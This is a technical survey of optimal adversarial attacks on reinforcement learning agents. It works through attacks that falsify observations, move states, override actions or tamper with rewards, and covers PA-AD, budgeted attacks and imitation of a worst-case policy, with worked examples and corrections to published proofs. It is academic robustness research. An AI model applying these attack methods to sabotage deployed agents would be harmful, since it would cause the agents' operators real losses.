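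Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved this equivalence, and Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set up the same decision process. Russo and Proutiere enforce the limits by leaving forbidden false states out of the adversary's options, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the adversary choose any state but attach a fixed reward C to forbidden choices. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* specifies that C is a large negative number. If the victim's rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, any C below −r_max(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is negative enough, because even the best possible future could not make up for one forbidden choice. At γ = 0.9, this bound is −19 r_max.

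The adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, so the earlier existence proof applies. With finitely many states, some deterministic, stationary attack is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary has no memory and does not randomise. In the finite discounted case, this assumption does not weaken the best attack.

The lowest values U(s) that the adversary can force satisfy

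U(s) = min over ŝ in N(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ]

and Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to U. The equation for V⁻ has a minimum over actions, whereas this one has a minimum over the victim's responses, each of which is an average over actions, so U(s) is never below V⁻(s).

### The two-state example under attack

The earlier two-state example shows how far apart U and V⁻ can be. Suppose the victim has two buttons that work in both states. "Hold" means "safe" in s0 and "stay" in s1, while "switch" means "go" in s0 and "back" in s1. The adversary may show the victim either state at any time.

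A victim that follows "safe, back" holds when it sees s0 and switches when it sees s1. Without an adversary, its value from s0 is 10. An adversary that always shows it the wrong state makes it go to s1 and stay there, which is the worst-case policy, and the victim's value falls to −7.

The best policy in this MDP, "go, back", presses "switch" in both states, so false observations don't affect it and its value remains at about 10.53.

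With probability 0.8, an intermediate victim presses the button that "safe, back" would press, and otherwise it presses the other one. It earns 9.48 from s0 without interference. The optimal attack again shows it the wrong state every time, but the victim still presses the harmless button one time in five, so its value falls only to −0.72, which is 6.28 above V⁻.

The best policy was immune here only by luck. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and a discount factor of 0.99 in which one action in each state earns 1 and the other earns 0. The best policy has a value of 100. The rewarded action is not the same in every state, so an adversary that may show the victim any state can always make it take the wrong action. The value then drops to 0, which is also V⁻ because no reward is negative. A victim that picks its actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the attack.

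### Why the victim's own Q-values can mislead an attacker

Some earlier attacks use the Q-function the victim learned in training to push it towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Russo and Proutiere object that those Q-values describe a victim that will not be disturbed later. The adversary needs the values of the victim under attack. Let ν be the attack, where ν(s) is the state the victim is shown when the true state is s, and let π_ν be the victim's resulting behaviour. The adversary's value is then −V^{π_ν}(s).

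For the "safe, back" victim, for example, the undisturbed Q-values in s0 are 10 for "safe" and 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 for "go". An attack that picks the action with the lower Q-value makes the victim play safe, as it would have done anyway, so the victim still gets 10. "Go" looks harmless only because the calculation assumes that the victim will come straight back from s1. An adversary that plans to interfere there as well can bring the value down to −7.

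### How an adversary solves its MDP

An adversary that knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the optimal attack by value iteration or policy iteration. One that knows neither can learn an attack by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward. According to Russo and Proutiere, it then only has to observe the states and the rewards. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* likewise treats the victim as a black box and needs no gradients from the victim's network. The adversary must still run its trial attacks on the victim or a faithful copy, because the victim's responses are part of what it is learning.

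The main difficulty is the number of options the adversary has. If it can show the victim any of n states, its MDP has n² state-action pairs, while the victim's has n times the number of actions. In a grid of 100 cells with five moves, that is 10,000 pairs against 500. When observations are images, there are too many options to list.

Russo and Proutiere deal with this in two ways. Someone who knows the system may be able to describe its state with a few features, such as the positions of the ball and the two bats in the video game Pong, and the adversary can then falsify those features. Otherwise, they train the attack with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions whose network outputs a single action instead of a score for each option. The network's last layer shortens any perturbation longer than κ to length κ.

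They also point out a shortcut for victims that don't randomise. Two false states that trigger the same action have the same consequences, so the adversary's Q-value for showing ŝ is

Q^ν(s, ŝ) = −Q^{π_ν}(s, π(ŝ))

The adversary can therefore learn one number for each pair of true state and victim action, instead of one for each pair of true state and false state. To do this, it has to see which actions the victim takes.

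### Attacks on states, actions and rewards

An adversary might also be able to move the victim, override its actions or tamper with its rewards. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* covers all of these by cutting each time step into four sub-steps:

| Sub-step | The attack state | What the adversary may replace | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | the true state s | the environment produces an observation o |
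| 2 | s, o | the observation o | the victim chooses an action a |
| 3 | s, o, a | the action a | the environment produces a reward r |
| 4 | s, o, a, r | the reward r | the environment moves to the next state |

Once the adversary replaces an item, later steps use the altered version. For example, if the adversary moves the victim from s to another state, the observation, the reward and the next state all depend on the new state.

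The state has to include more information as a time step proceeds, because the true state alone no longer determines what comes next. At the third sub-step, the adversary must know which action the victim chose before deciding whether to override it. The adversary's allowed actions can also depend on what has just happened, for example if a false observation must look similar to the true one. Once the time step is over, the adversary needs only the new state.

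The adversary collects its reward at the fourth sub-step. If it only wants to do damage, this reward is the negative of the victim's. Each original step now consists of four sub-steps, so the discount factor per sub-step must be γ^(1/4), or about 0.974 for γ = 0.9. A reward at the fourth sub-step has already been discounted three times, which scales all values in the attacker's MDP by γ^(3/4) but doesn't change which attack is best.

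By Proposition 1 in the paper, the optimal value of this MDP is the most the adversary can achieve with any attack, and any optimal deterministic, stationary policy for it is an optimal attack. An adversary without access to some channel can only change nothing at that sub-step, so the observation attacks of Zhang and colleagues are a special case.

False rewards can't change the behaviour of a fixed victim without memory, because it doesn't react to its rewards. The adversary can lower the rewards the victim receives by always reporting the lowest permitted value, but this does no damage if damage means reward actually lost in the environment. Tampering with rewards can do serious damage when the victim learns from them.

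### When finding the optimal attack is tractable

The polynomial bounds on computation and samples mentioned earlier come from Proposition 2 in the same paper. They hold because the attacker's MDP is only polynomially larger than the original environment. For a grid of 100 cells with five actions and three possible rewards, the four kinds of attack state add up to at most

100 + 100² + 100² × 5 + 100² × 5 × 3 = 210,100

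Because of the last term, the number of attack states is infinite if the adversary can alter rewards and there are infinitely many possible reward values, so the possible values must be finite in number. Without reward attacks, neither this condition nor the fourth kind of state is needed. Simple cases need far fewer states. For a deterministic victim without memory, in a fully observed environment with deterministic rewards, the paper's appendix gives a version that uses only the original states, in which the adversary makes one change per time step.

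The adversary must also observe the interaction in real time, including the true state, to know which attack state it is in. With this access, it can experience its own MDP by interfering with the victim as it runs. However, the proof of the learning claim cites a result by Sidford and colleagues (2018) for learners with access to a simulator, while an adversary that can only disturb a running victim has only episodes to learn from.

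The last condition concerns the victim's memory. If the victim's actions depend on its recent history, the attack state has to include that history. The size of the attacker's MDP is then polynomial in the size of the victim's policy, written out as a table from histories to action probabilities. For a victim that remembers its last five observations in a 100-cell grid, that table has ten billion rows. The guarantee is therefore useful for victims with short memories but of little use for one with a large recurrent network.

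For environments too large for tables, the paper covers the linear case. An environment is linear with dimension d if every transition probability is the inner product of two vectors of length d, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. By Theorem 1, if the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, the attacker's MDP is also linear, with dimension at most one more than the larger of theirs. The sub-steps are meant to make this possible, because each involves only π or T, whereas T̂ multiplies the two.

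The proof of this theorem appears to have a gap. It shows that the right successors get the right probabilities, but not that the wrong successors get zero. Every attack state within a time step has to include the true state, so two different true states never lead to the same attack state. Their rows in the transition table therefore don't overlap, which makes them linearly independent, so the dimension is at least the number of true states. For example, suppose an environment has 1,000 states, each step leads to a random one, the observation is always blank and the reward is always 0. This environment and any policy in it each have dimension 1, but the attacker's MDP needs at least 1,000 dimensions, not the 2 stated in the theorem.

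In observation attacks, an adversary that knows the victim's policy can fix this by averaging the feature vectors of (s, a) over the victim's action distribution at ŝ. With these averages as features, T̂ is linear with the same dimension as the environment, for any victim policy.

### Three attacks on a grid

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* compares the channels on a 10 by 10 grid with lava in some cells. The victim starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps. It receives 1 for entering the goal in the bottom-right corner and 1 for every further step there, and it loses 20 whenever it enters lava. Reaching the goal takes at least 18 moves, so the best possible value is 3, which the victim's policy achieves. The adversary may interfere only in two regions, at the top right and the bottom left, and the victim's path runs through the top-right one.

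| Optimal attack on | Victim's value |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3 |
| observations | −100 |
| the true state | 0 |
| actions | −160 |

These numbers correspond to five entries into lava when the adversary falsifies observations and eight when it overrides actions. Moving the victim directly does the least damage of the three attacks, although it looks like the strongest power. The adversary can put the victim in lava, but the victim then sees where it is and walks out. The value of 0 implies that the victim never incurred the penalty, presumably because the penalty applies to moving into lava and not to being put there. When its observations are false, the victim keeps walking into lava by following its own good policy.

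The ranking is specific to this grid and reward function. State attacks would do better if the victim were penalized for each step in lava. The damage also depends on the victim's route. Another path, between the two regions, has the same value of 3 but gives the adversary no chance to interfere.

### Reachable policies

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, look at the same problem from the side of the victim's behaviour. Whatever the adversary shows, the victim ends up following some policy π_ν, with

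π_ν(a | s) = π(a | ν(s))

The reachable policies are all the π_ν that permitted attacks can produce. An optimal attack produces the reachable policy with the lowest value. The value of a given π_ν depends only on the environment, not on whether the adversary produced it by falsifying observations or by altering actions.

When the victim is deterministic, the permitted false observations determine which actions the adversary can trigger in each state. The adversary therefore faces the original MDP with negated rewards and only those actions available. If it can trigger every action in every state, the optimal attack makes the victim follow the worst-case policy π⁻. In the two-state example, the adversary can make a victim whose policy is "safe, back" follow any of the four deterministic policies, but it cannot change the behavior of a victim whose policy is "go, back".

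When the victim randomises, the adversary chooses among probability distributions instead of actions. The victim that errs one time in five again has four reachable policies, but none is deterministic, so the adversary cannot reach π⁻.

Sun and colleagues plot the two sets for an MDP with two states and three actions, with one state's value on each axis. They sample five million random policies and 100,000 random perturbations of one victim. The values of all policies fill a polygon, and the values the adversary can reach fill a smaller polygon inside it. The adversary is looking for the bottom-left corner of the smaller polygon, while V⁻ is at the bottom-left corner of the larger one. Sun and colleagues also prove that the reachable values form a shape with flat sides, which may have dents, for any finite MDP and any victim whose action probabilities vary continuously with what it observes.

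Their main theorem states that some optimal attack always leads to a policy on the outermost boundary of the reachable policies, so the search can be limited to this boundary. A reachable policy is on the boundary if there is no state in which the adversary can push the victim's action probabilities any further away from π in the same direction.

The proof uses a result from Dadashi and colleagues (2019) about two policies that differ in only one state. As one policy is gradually blended into the other, the values either rise throughout, fall throughout or stay the same. The value of the state where the policies differ is x/(1 − y), where x is the expected reward before the agent returns to that state and y is the average discount by the time it returns. Both x and y change linearly with the blend, and a ratio of two linear functions cannot switch between rising and falling as long as its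 denominator stays positive.

Now suppose an optimal attack leads to a policy that is not on the boundary. Then in some state the adversary could push further in the same direction. Pushing less far can't lower the victim's value, since the attack is optimal. The value moves in only one direction along the line, so pushing further can't raise it. The adversary can therefore push to the boundary in that state without weakening the attack, and then do the same in the other states.

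So once the adversary has picked a direction, it can always use the largest disturbance allowed. Picking the direction still requires planning, because an attack that changes the victim's behaviour as much as possible at every step may lead the victim to harmless states.

### The director and the actor

Sun and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm called PA-AD, which splits the adversary into a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning. At each step it observes the true state and proposes a direction in which to change the victim's action probabilities. The actor, which doesn't learn, searches the permitted observations for the one that moves the victim furthest in that direction. The victim acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

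For a deterministic victim, the director chooses a target action instead. The actor then looks for the permitted observation that gives this action the largest margin over the victim's other actions. If any permitted observation can make the victim take the target action, this one will, so splitting the attack between director and actor doesn't weaken it. Sun and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of victim, an optimal director and an exact actor together produce an optimal attack.

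An adversary that chooses whole observations has to pick a value for every pixel of an image. The director instead picks one of the victim's actions, of which an Atari game has at most 18, or a vector with one entry per action, so its action space is far smaller and easier to explore. Its state space is just as large, and it still has to work out which sequences of mistakes will hurt the victim most.

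A drawback of the method is that the actor needs to know the victim's policy to predict its response to each candidate observation, whereas the adversaries of Russo and Proutiere and of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* do not need this knowledge. The actor's search is also inexact in practice. For victims that randomise, Sun and colleagues replace the exact problem with a simpler one that trades off distance against direction, and they solve it with a single gradient step. They acknowledge that their implementation only approximates the optimal attack they formulate, and that with deep reinforcement learning the director may not find its own best policy either. They expect the director's difficulty to matter more in large environments, so they argue for a smaller action space. Their scores on Atari games and simulated robots, discussed later,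 mostly support this.

### The effect of the perturbation radius

A larger radius κ adds reachable policies and removes none, so the victim's value under the optimal attack never rises as κ grows. For a deterministic victim with a finite set of actions, this value falls in jumps, each at a radius where a new action becomes reachable. Once every action is reachable in every state, the value is V⁻ and increasing κ has no further effect.

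Zhang and colleagues bound the damage in terms of the victim's sensitivity. Let D be the greatest total variation distance between the victim's action probabilities in a true state and in a permitted false one. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no action in common. The optimal attack then lowers the value of any state by at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] r_max D

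Russo and Proutiere prove a similar bound. They add that if the victim's policy is smooth, so that D is at most Lκ for some constant L, the damage is at most proportional to κ.

These bounds are loose. At γ = 0.9, the one above is 182 r_max D. But all values lie between −10 r_max and 10 r_max, so no attack can reduce the victim's value by more than 20 r_max, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.11. For a deterministic victim, D is either 0, meaning the attack does nothing, or 1, which makes the bound uninformative. The formula supports the advice to train smooth policies, but it is a poor estimate of how much damage a particular adversary can do.

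### A limited number of attacks

So far the adversary could interfere at every step. If it may do so only K times, because each attack risks detection, it must also consider how many attacks are left, not just the true state. Adding this counter to the state gives an MDP again, with K + 1 copies of each original state. In each copy, the adversary can leave the victim alone and keep the counter unchanged or, if any attacks remain, attack and reduce the counter by one. The optimal attack is still deterministic, but it may treat the same original state differently depending on the counter.

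With the "safe, back" victim, a single attack from s0 is worse than useless. It sends the victim to s1 and earns it an extra reward on the way, and the victim then returns unharmed, so its value rises from 10 to 10.1. An adversary with one attack should therefore keep it. With k attacks, where k is at least 2, the adversary should use one to send the victim to s1 and the rest to keep it there. This brings the value down to −7 + 19 × 0.9ᵏ:

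| Attacks allowed | Victim's value from s0 |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.39 |
| 10 | about −0.38 |
| no limit | −7 |

The damage is not proportional to the number of attacks.

### A limit on the average cost

A different kind of budget limits the attack's expected total cost, so the adversary may exceed the limit in some runs if it stays far enough below it in others. The adversary's problem is then a constrained MDP, in which it minimises the victim's expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a cap. The best attack may have to randomise.

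Suppose that each false observation shown to the "safe, back" victim costs 1, discounted like the rewards, and that the expected total cost may not exceed 5. Lying at every step would cost 10. Lying only in s0 would cost about 5.26, which is also over the limit, and would raise the victim's value anyway. A deterministic stationary attack can therefore do no damage from s0. A randomized attack that lies in s0 with probability 1/11 at each step, and always lies in s1, has an expected cost of exactly 5 and lowers the victim's value from 10 to 1.5. A deterministic attack that can depend on the time step does almost as well, lowering the value to about 1.87 by waiting seven steps and then always lying.

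With one budget constraint and finitely many states, the adversary needs to randomise in at most one state. The problem can be written as a linear program whose unknowns are the discounted frequencies of each state and action. It has one equation per state and one more for the budget, so some solution has at most one more positive frequency than visited states. The right probabilities depend on the starting state, because the budget must cover the whole run from there, whereas in the unconstrained problem one attack is optimal from every starting state.

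### An adversary that can't see the state

In all these constructions, the adversary sees the true state before it acts. If it sees only part of the state, or a noisy signal, its problem is a partially observed MDP. Its best action may then depend on everything it has seen so far, which it can summarise as a belief, a probability for each possible state. Beliefs form a continuous set even when there are only two states, and planning over them can be far harder than planning over states.

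The adversary doesn't need to see the state if it can work it out. Nothing in the two-state example is random, so an adversary that knew the starting state could track the "safe, back" victim without seeing later states. But if the run starts in s0 or s1 with equal probability, and the adversary sees neither the state nor the rewards, the victim remains equally likely to be in either state whatever the adversary shows. Showing s1 makes the victim press "switch", which gives an average reward of 1 per step, and showing s0 makes it press "hold", which gives an average of 0. The adversary's best attack is therefore to always show s0, which gives the victim an expected total of 0. An adversary that saw the states would reduce this to −8.5.

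If the adversary sees the rewards but not the states, it can show s0 once and check the reward. A reward of 1 means the victim is in s0, and a reward of −1 means it is in s1. From then on the adversary knows the state at every step, and the victim's expected total is −7.65.

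## Is pushing the victim towards the worst-case policy the best attack?

Solving the attacker's MDP takes a lot of computation when observations are images. Qiaoben and colleagues avoid most of this work by training π⁻ without involving the victim and then making the victim imitate it. This attack is optimal if the adversary can make the victim follow π⁻ in every state where the choice of action matters. Otherwise, imitating π⁻ may do no damage even when another permitted attack would.

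### How the two-stage attack works

The adversary first trains π⁻ on the flipped reward with an ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO, which improves a policy in small steps. It then runs alongside the victim. For each true state s, it looks for the permitted false state ŝ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the victim's response from π⁻:

KL = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) ln [ π(a | ŝ) / π⁻(a | s) ]

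The divergence is 0 if the two distributions agree, and it is large if the victim often takes actions that π⁻ rarely takes. The search for ŝ follows the gradient of the victim's network, so the adversary has to know that network. In the stronger version of the attack, the search takes ten small steps away from the true observation.

The learning stage plans ahead but only chooses among ordinary actions, while the search handles whole images but doesn't plan. PA-AD, the director-and-actor method described earlier, divides the work in a similar way, but its director trains with the victim in the loop and so learns which actions it can make the victim take. The two-stage attack learns π⁻ without the victim, so the same π⁻ can be used against every victim in the same environment, but it may rely on actions that a particular victim will never take.

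Qiaoben and colleagues derive the method from the problem of finding the optimal attack. Let π_ν again be the victim's behaviour under attack ν. In each state, the adversary would like the response with the lowest average Q-value,

Σₐ π_ν(a | s) Q^{π_ν}(s, a)

but Q^{π_ν} depends on how the victim will behave under attack later on. They therefore replace it with Q^{π⁻}. If the adversary could produce any response it liked, π⁻ would minimise the new average, so they then replace "lowest average" with "closest to π⁻", even for an adversary with limited powers. Either replacement can make the attack weaker.

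### Pessimistic and optimistic assumptions

According to Qiaoben and colleagues, earlier targeted attacks are based on a "pessimistic" assumption, Q^{π_ν} ≈ Q^π, meaning that the adversary chooses its disturbance as if the victim will behave almost normally afterwards. They instead make the "optimistic" assumption that Q^{π_ν} ≈ Q^{π⁻}, so the adversary chooses as if the victim will do the worst possible thing from then on.

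The two-state example from the earlier sections supports pushing the victim towards the worst-case policy. The "safe, back" victim's own Q-values misled the adversary there, whereas the Q-values under π⁻ lead it to the optimal attack.

Qiaoben and colleagues defend their assumption on the practical grounds that the performance of attacked victims tends to be closer to that of π⁻ than to that of the undisturbed victim. However, whether the attack picks the right actions depends on whether Q^{π⁻} ranks the actions in each state in the same order as the true Q-values under attack, not on the total reward. The rankings can differ in a single important state even when total rewards are close.

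### Why untargeted attacks can miss the optimum

An untargeted attack tries to make the victim do anything other than what it would normally do. Qiaoben and colleagues show with two gridworlds that this may not be the most harmful attack. In both, one final cell is worth 1 and another is worth −1.

In the first grid, the routes to both final cells pass through the same cell, where both the best and worst-case policies move right. An attack that disturbs the victim at every step lowers the probability of this move, so it makes the victim less likely to reach the −1. Similarly, in the two-state example, an adversary that steered the victim away from "go", the best policy's choice in s0, would protect it.

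The second grid concerns attacks that may leave the victim alone at some steps. Such an attack can let the victim make its usual move or change it with an untargeted algorithm, which determines the replacement. The −1 lies in a third direction, where neither move leads. If the algorithm did send the victim there, moving the −1 to another cell would restore the counterexample.

Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for an adversary with limited power over a victim that randomises. In their construction, the victim can end the episode in the first state or go on to a second state, where it ends with a high or a low reward. Suppose that ending at once gives 0.5 and the rewards in the second state are 1 and 0. The victim goes on with probability 0.6, then gets the 1 with probability 0.6, and the adversary can shift each probability by 0.2. Both attacks considered here lower the probability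 of getting the 1 to 0.4. Going on is the victim's better action, so an attack on its best actions also lowers the probability of going on to 0.4, and the victim earns an average of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46. The optimal attack instead raises the probability of going on to 0.8, because the adversary can do more damage in the second state, and the victim earns an average of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42.

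These examples are good reasons to give the attack a target, but they don't show that π⁻ is the right one. An adversary that can target any policy can produce every reachable policy by targeting it, so some targeted attack is always optimal. But the target of that attack may be very different from π⁻.

### A victim that the adversary can't sway later

A new example uses an MDP without discounting. In s0, the victim can stop, which ends the episode with a reward of −1, or continue to s1. In s1, it can collect a reward of 1 or crash and receive −10, and either action ends the episode. The victim's policy is to continue and collect, so it earns 1. The worst-case policy is to continue and crash, so V⁻ is −10.

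Suppose that the adversary can make the victim take either action in s0 but can't influence it in s1, perhaps because the victim collects there under every permitted false observation. In s0, the victim already chooses the same action as π⁻, so the two-stage attack changes nothing. In s1, the attack tries to make the victim crash but fails. The victim therefore earns 1, the same as it would without an adversary. The optimal attack instead makes the victim stop in s0, for a reward of −1.

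This failure has nothing to do with learning. The adversary knows π⁻ exactly, so α̂, the measure of its ability introduced earlier, is 0. The error comes from the optimistic assumption, which values "continue" at −10 when its value under attack is 1. Here the pessimistic assumption gives the right answer, since it values "continue" at 1 and "stop" at −1. Which assumption works better depends on where the adversary has influence:

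| The adversary can sway the victim in | Imitating π⁻ | Using the victim's own Q-values | Optimal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 only | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| s1 only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| both states | −10 | −1 | −10 |

Partial influence in s1 can be enough to make imitation the best attack. If the adversary can make the victim crash with probability q, continuing is worth 1 − 11q on average, which is less than the −1 for stopping when q exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Below this threshold, the adversary should make the victim stop. The two-stage attack makes the same choice in s0 for every q, because the adversary trains π⁻ without reference to the victim.

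### Equally close to π⁻ but not equally harmful

Even when a decision has no later consequences to misjudge, the reachable policy closest to π⁻ may not be the most harmful one. Sun and colleagues show this with a single decision between three actions. The actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the victim chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its expected reward is 0.75. The worst-case policy always takes the third action, and the adversary can move 0.2 of the victim's probability to it.

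| Probability taken from | Resulting probabilities | Expected reward | Total variation distance from π⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| first action | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| second action | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.8 |

Both attacks raise the probability of the worst action as far as possible, and both are equally close to π⁻, because the distance does not depend on which of the better actions loses probability. An adversary that minimised the average Q-value under π⁻ would take the probability from the first action. The method replaces this average with a distance, so it treats the two attacks as equally good.

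This failure is milder than the one in the chain with the crash, where the closest policy is unique and harmless. Here one of the closest policies is optimal, and the adversary might choose it by luck.

The KL divergence doesn't break the tie if π⁻ is deterministic, because it is infinite for both attacks. A trained network usually gives every action some probability, and the small probabilities of the other actions then determine which attack the adversary picks. For example, if a trained π⁻ has probabilities 0.015, 0.005 and 0.98, the KL divergence is smallest when all of the 0.2 comes from the second action, so the adversary picks the weaker attack. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes all of the 0.2 from the first action and picks the stronger attack.

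The tie-break is therefore reliable if the trained policy gives less probability to actions that earn more. Training that rewards randomness can produce such a policy, but training that only maximises reward need not, since the ideal policy never takes either of these actions. In their experiments, Qiaoben and colleagues add the attacked policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the KL divergence. Taken literally, the sum is −Σₐ π_ν(a | s) ln π⁻(a | s). If the probabilities under π⁻ fall exponentially as the Q-value rises, minimising this sum is the same as minimising the average Q-value, the objective that the distance replaced.

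### The exact cost of departing from π⁻

An identity in policy optimisation explains both counterexamples. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is what an agent gains by taking action a once and then following π. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit the identity to Kakade and Langford. With π⁻ as the reference policy, it becomes

V^{π_ν} − V⁻ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A^{π⁻}(sₜ, aₜ) ]

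where the states and actions are those of the attacked victim. No action has a negative advantage over π⁻, because otherwise taking it would lower the reward further. An attack therefore falls short of V⁻ by the total advantage of the actions that the victim takes under attack.

In the chain, collecting in s1 has an advantage of 11 over crashing, and stopping in s0 has an advantage of −1 − (−10) = 9. An adversary that imitates the worst-case policy avoids a loss of 9 in s0 but then has to accept a loss of 11 in s1. In the example with three actions, the advantages are the rewards, so the adversary loses twice as much when the victim departs to the first action as when it departs to the second. The optimal attack minimises the total loss from these departures, while an imitating adversary tries to minimise how far the victim departs from the worst-case policy in each state.

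### The performance bound

Qiaoben and colleagues support their method with an upper bound on what the attacked victim can earn:

V^{π_ν} ≤ V⁻ + α̂ + Cβ₁/(1 − γ) + 2γC√(β₀/2)/(1 − γ)²

The number α̂ allows for a target that isn't quite the worst policy. The other quantities compare the attacked victim with the target, which they also write as π⁻:

| Symbol | Definition |
|---|---|
| C | the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the victim's actions over the target |
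| β₁ | the largest value of \|π_ν(a \| s)/π⁻(a \| s) − 1\| over all states and actions |
| β₀ | the largest KL divergence of the victim's response from the target, over all states |

The argument starts from an inequality by Achiam and colleagues that bounds the gap between two policies by an average advantage over the states the reference policy visits, plus a correction because the other policy may visit different states. The β₁ term is supposed to bound the average advantage. The β₀ term bounds the correction, and its factor of 1/(1 − γ)² makes it large when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, this term is 19,800 × C√(β₀/2).

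If π⁻ is deterministic and the victim gives any other action positive probability, both β₁ and β₀ are infinite because each involves division by zero. This is the normal case in theory, since every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic worst-case policy. The bound is never informative for a target that is exactly worst from every state. Either the victim sometimes takes an action that the target never takes, and the bound is infinite, or all of the victim's actions have zero advantage, so it earns exactly V⁻ and there is no gap to bound.

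The bound could still be useful for an imperfect target, such as a trained network that gives every action some probability. For such targets, however, the proof contains an error. It correctly rewrites the average advantage in a state as

E_{a∼π_ν}[A] = E_{a∼π⁻}[ (π_ν/π⁻ − 1) A ]

and then takes β₁ outside the expectation, to get at most β₁ E_{a∼π⁻}[A]. This would be valid if advantages were never negative. But a policy's advantages over itself always average to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. The expression on the right is β₁ × 0 = 0, and the step would imply that departing from the target never gains the victim anything on average.

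The final bound can fail too. Suppose a single state repeats forever, with two actions that give rewards of 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The only target available to the adversary picks each action half the time, so its value is 5, V⁻ is 0 and α̂ is 5. Under attack, the victim takes the better action with probability 0.51, so it earns 5.1. C is 0.01, β₁ is 0.02 and √(β₀/2) is about 0.01. The bound is therefore 5 + 0.002 + 0.018 = 5.02, which is less than the 5.1 the victim earns.

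The problem is that C shrinks together with β₁ and √β₀ as the imitation improves, so the products of C with each of them shrink with the square of the distance from the target, while the true gap shrinks only in proportion to that distance. Replacing C in the β₁ term with the largest average absolute advantage under the target repairs the proof. In the example, this advantage is 0.5, and the bound rises to 5.118.

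Qiaoben and colleagues also use the bound to argue that their attack beats any given rival if β₁ is below a certain threshold. This argument also contains algebra mistakes. The condition is quadratic in √β₁, so the threshold applies to √β₁, not β₁, and a factor C is missing under the square root. If γ = 0.9, C = 1 and the rival leaves the victim 10 points above the target's value, the threshold is about 0.078, so β₁ must be below 0.006. Every action probability in every state would have to be within 0.6% of the target's, which is hard to achieve by adding a little noise to an image. Even the corrected condition relies on a bound that can fail.

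### When imitation is optimal, and when it is good enough

Imitating π⁻ is optimal if, in every state that π⁻ can reach from the initial state, the victim either already takes the same action as π⁻ or can be made to take it by a disturbance. The attack then reaches V⁻, and no attack can do better.

If there are several worst-case policies, it may matter which one the adversary has learned. Suppose two actions are equally harmful but the adversary can trigger only one of them. The attack succeeds if the learned policy uses that action and fails if it uses the other. Neither V⁻ nor α̂ distinguishes between the two policies.

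Imitation can also be optimal when the adversary can't reach π⁻. In the two-state example, the optimal attack on the victim that presses the wrong button one time in five is also the attack that brings it closest to "go, stay".

More generally, the advantage identity gives a simple guarantee for an exact worst-case target. If the attacked victim's total variation distance from π⁻ is at most D in every state, and no single departure gains it more than A_max, then

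V^{π_ν} ≤ V⁻ + D × A_max/(1 − γ)

In this example, D is 0.2 and A_max is 3.7, the gain from choosing "back" in s1. The victim is guaranteed to end up at most 7.4 above V⁻, and it actually ends up 6.28 above. Qiaoben and colleagues' bound is infinite here. The simple guarantee can also be too weak to help. In the chain with the crash, for example, it allows for the whole loss of 11.

Imitation is therefore a useful approximation when the adversary can almost always trigger the actions that π⁻ needs, or when the victim gains little from the departures from π⁻ that the adversary can't prevent. This may well describe many image-based victims, whose actions can change after tiny disturbances, and it would fit the near-minimal Atari scores that Qiaoben and colleagues report. Imitation is a poor approximation when π⁻ passes up the chance to cause the victim a modest, certain loss and instead pursues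 a disaster that depends on one action the adversary can't trigger.

An adversary can test for this by measuring the Q-values of the victim under attack and checking whether another permitted disturbance would lower them. In the chain, this check immediately shows that stopping is worth −1 and continuing is worth 1. If the adversary keeps measuring and correcting its attack, it is in effect doing policy iteration in the attacker's MDP, which is the planning that the two-stage method was meant to avoid.

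Some attackers want a particular behaviour for its own sake. Schott and colleagues describe the Behavior Imitation Attack of Yamabe and colleagues (2024), which trains an adversary to make the victim reproduce demonstrations of a target policy. It compares how often each state and action occurs over whole runs, rather than action probabilities one state at a time. Imitating π⁻ in the chain would still fail, because a victim that continues and collects shares its first step with π⁻, while one that stops shares nothing. *RAT* (2024) also aims at chosen behaviour, but it expresses the goal as a reward function based on human preferences, which the adversary maximises in an MDP that includes the fixed victim. The adversary can then take account of what the victim will do later.

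## How much interaction does it take to learn the worst-case policy?

An adversary that doesn't know the transitions has to learn π⁻ by trying actions. It can do this in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, and researchers now know fairly precisely how the number of trials needed grows with the size of the environment. They derived these results for learners that maximize reward, but the results also apply to an adversary that minimizes it.

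### Three meanings of "can learn"

The weakest meaning is convergence in the limit. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves one entry towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

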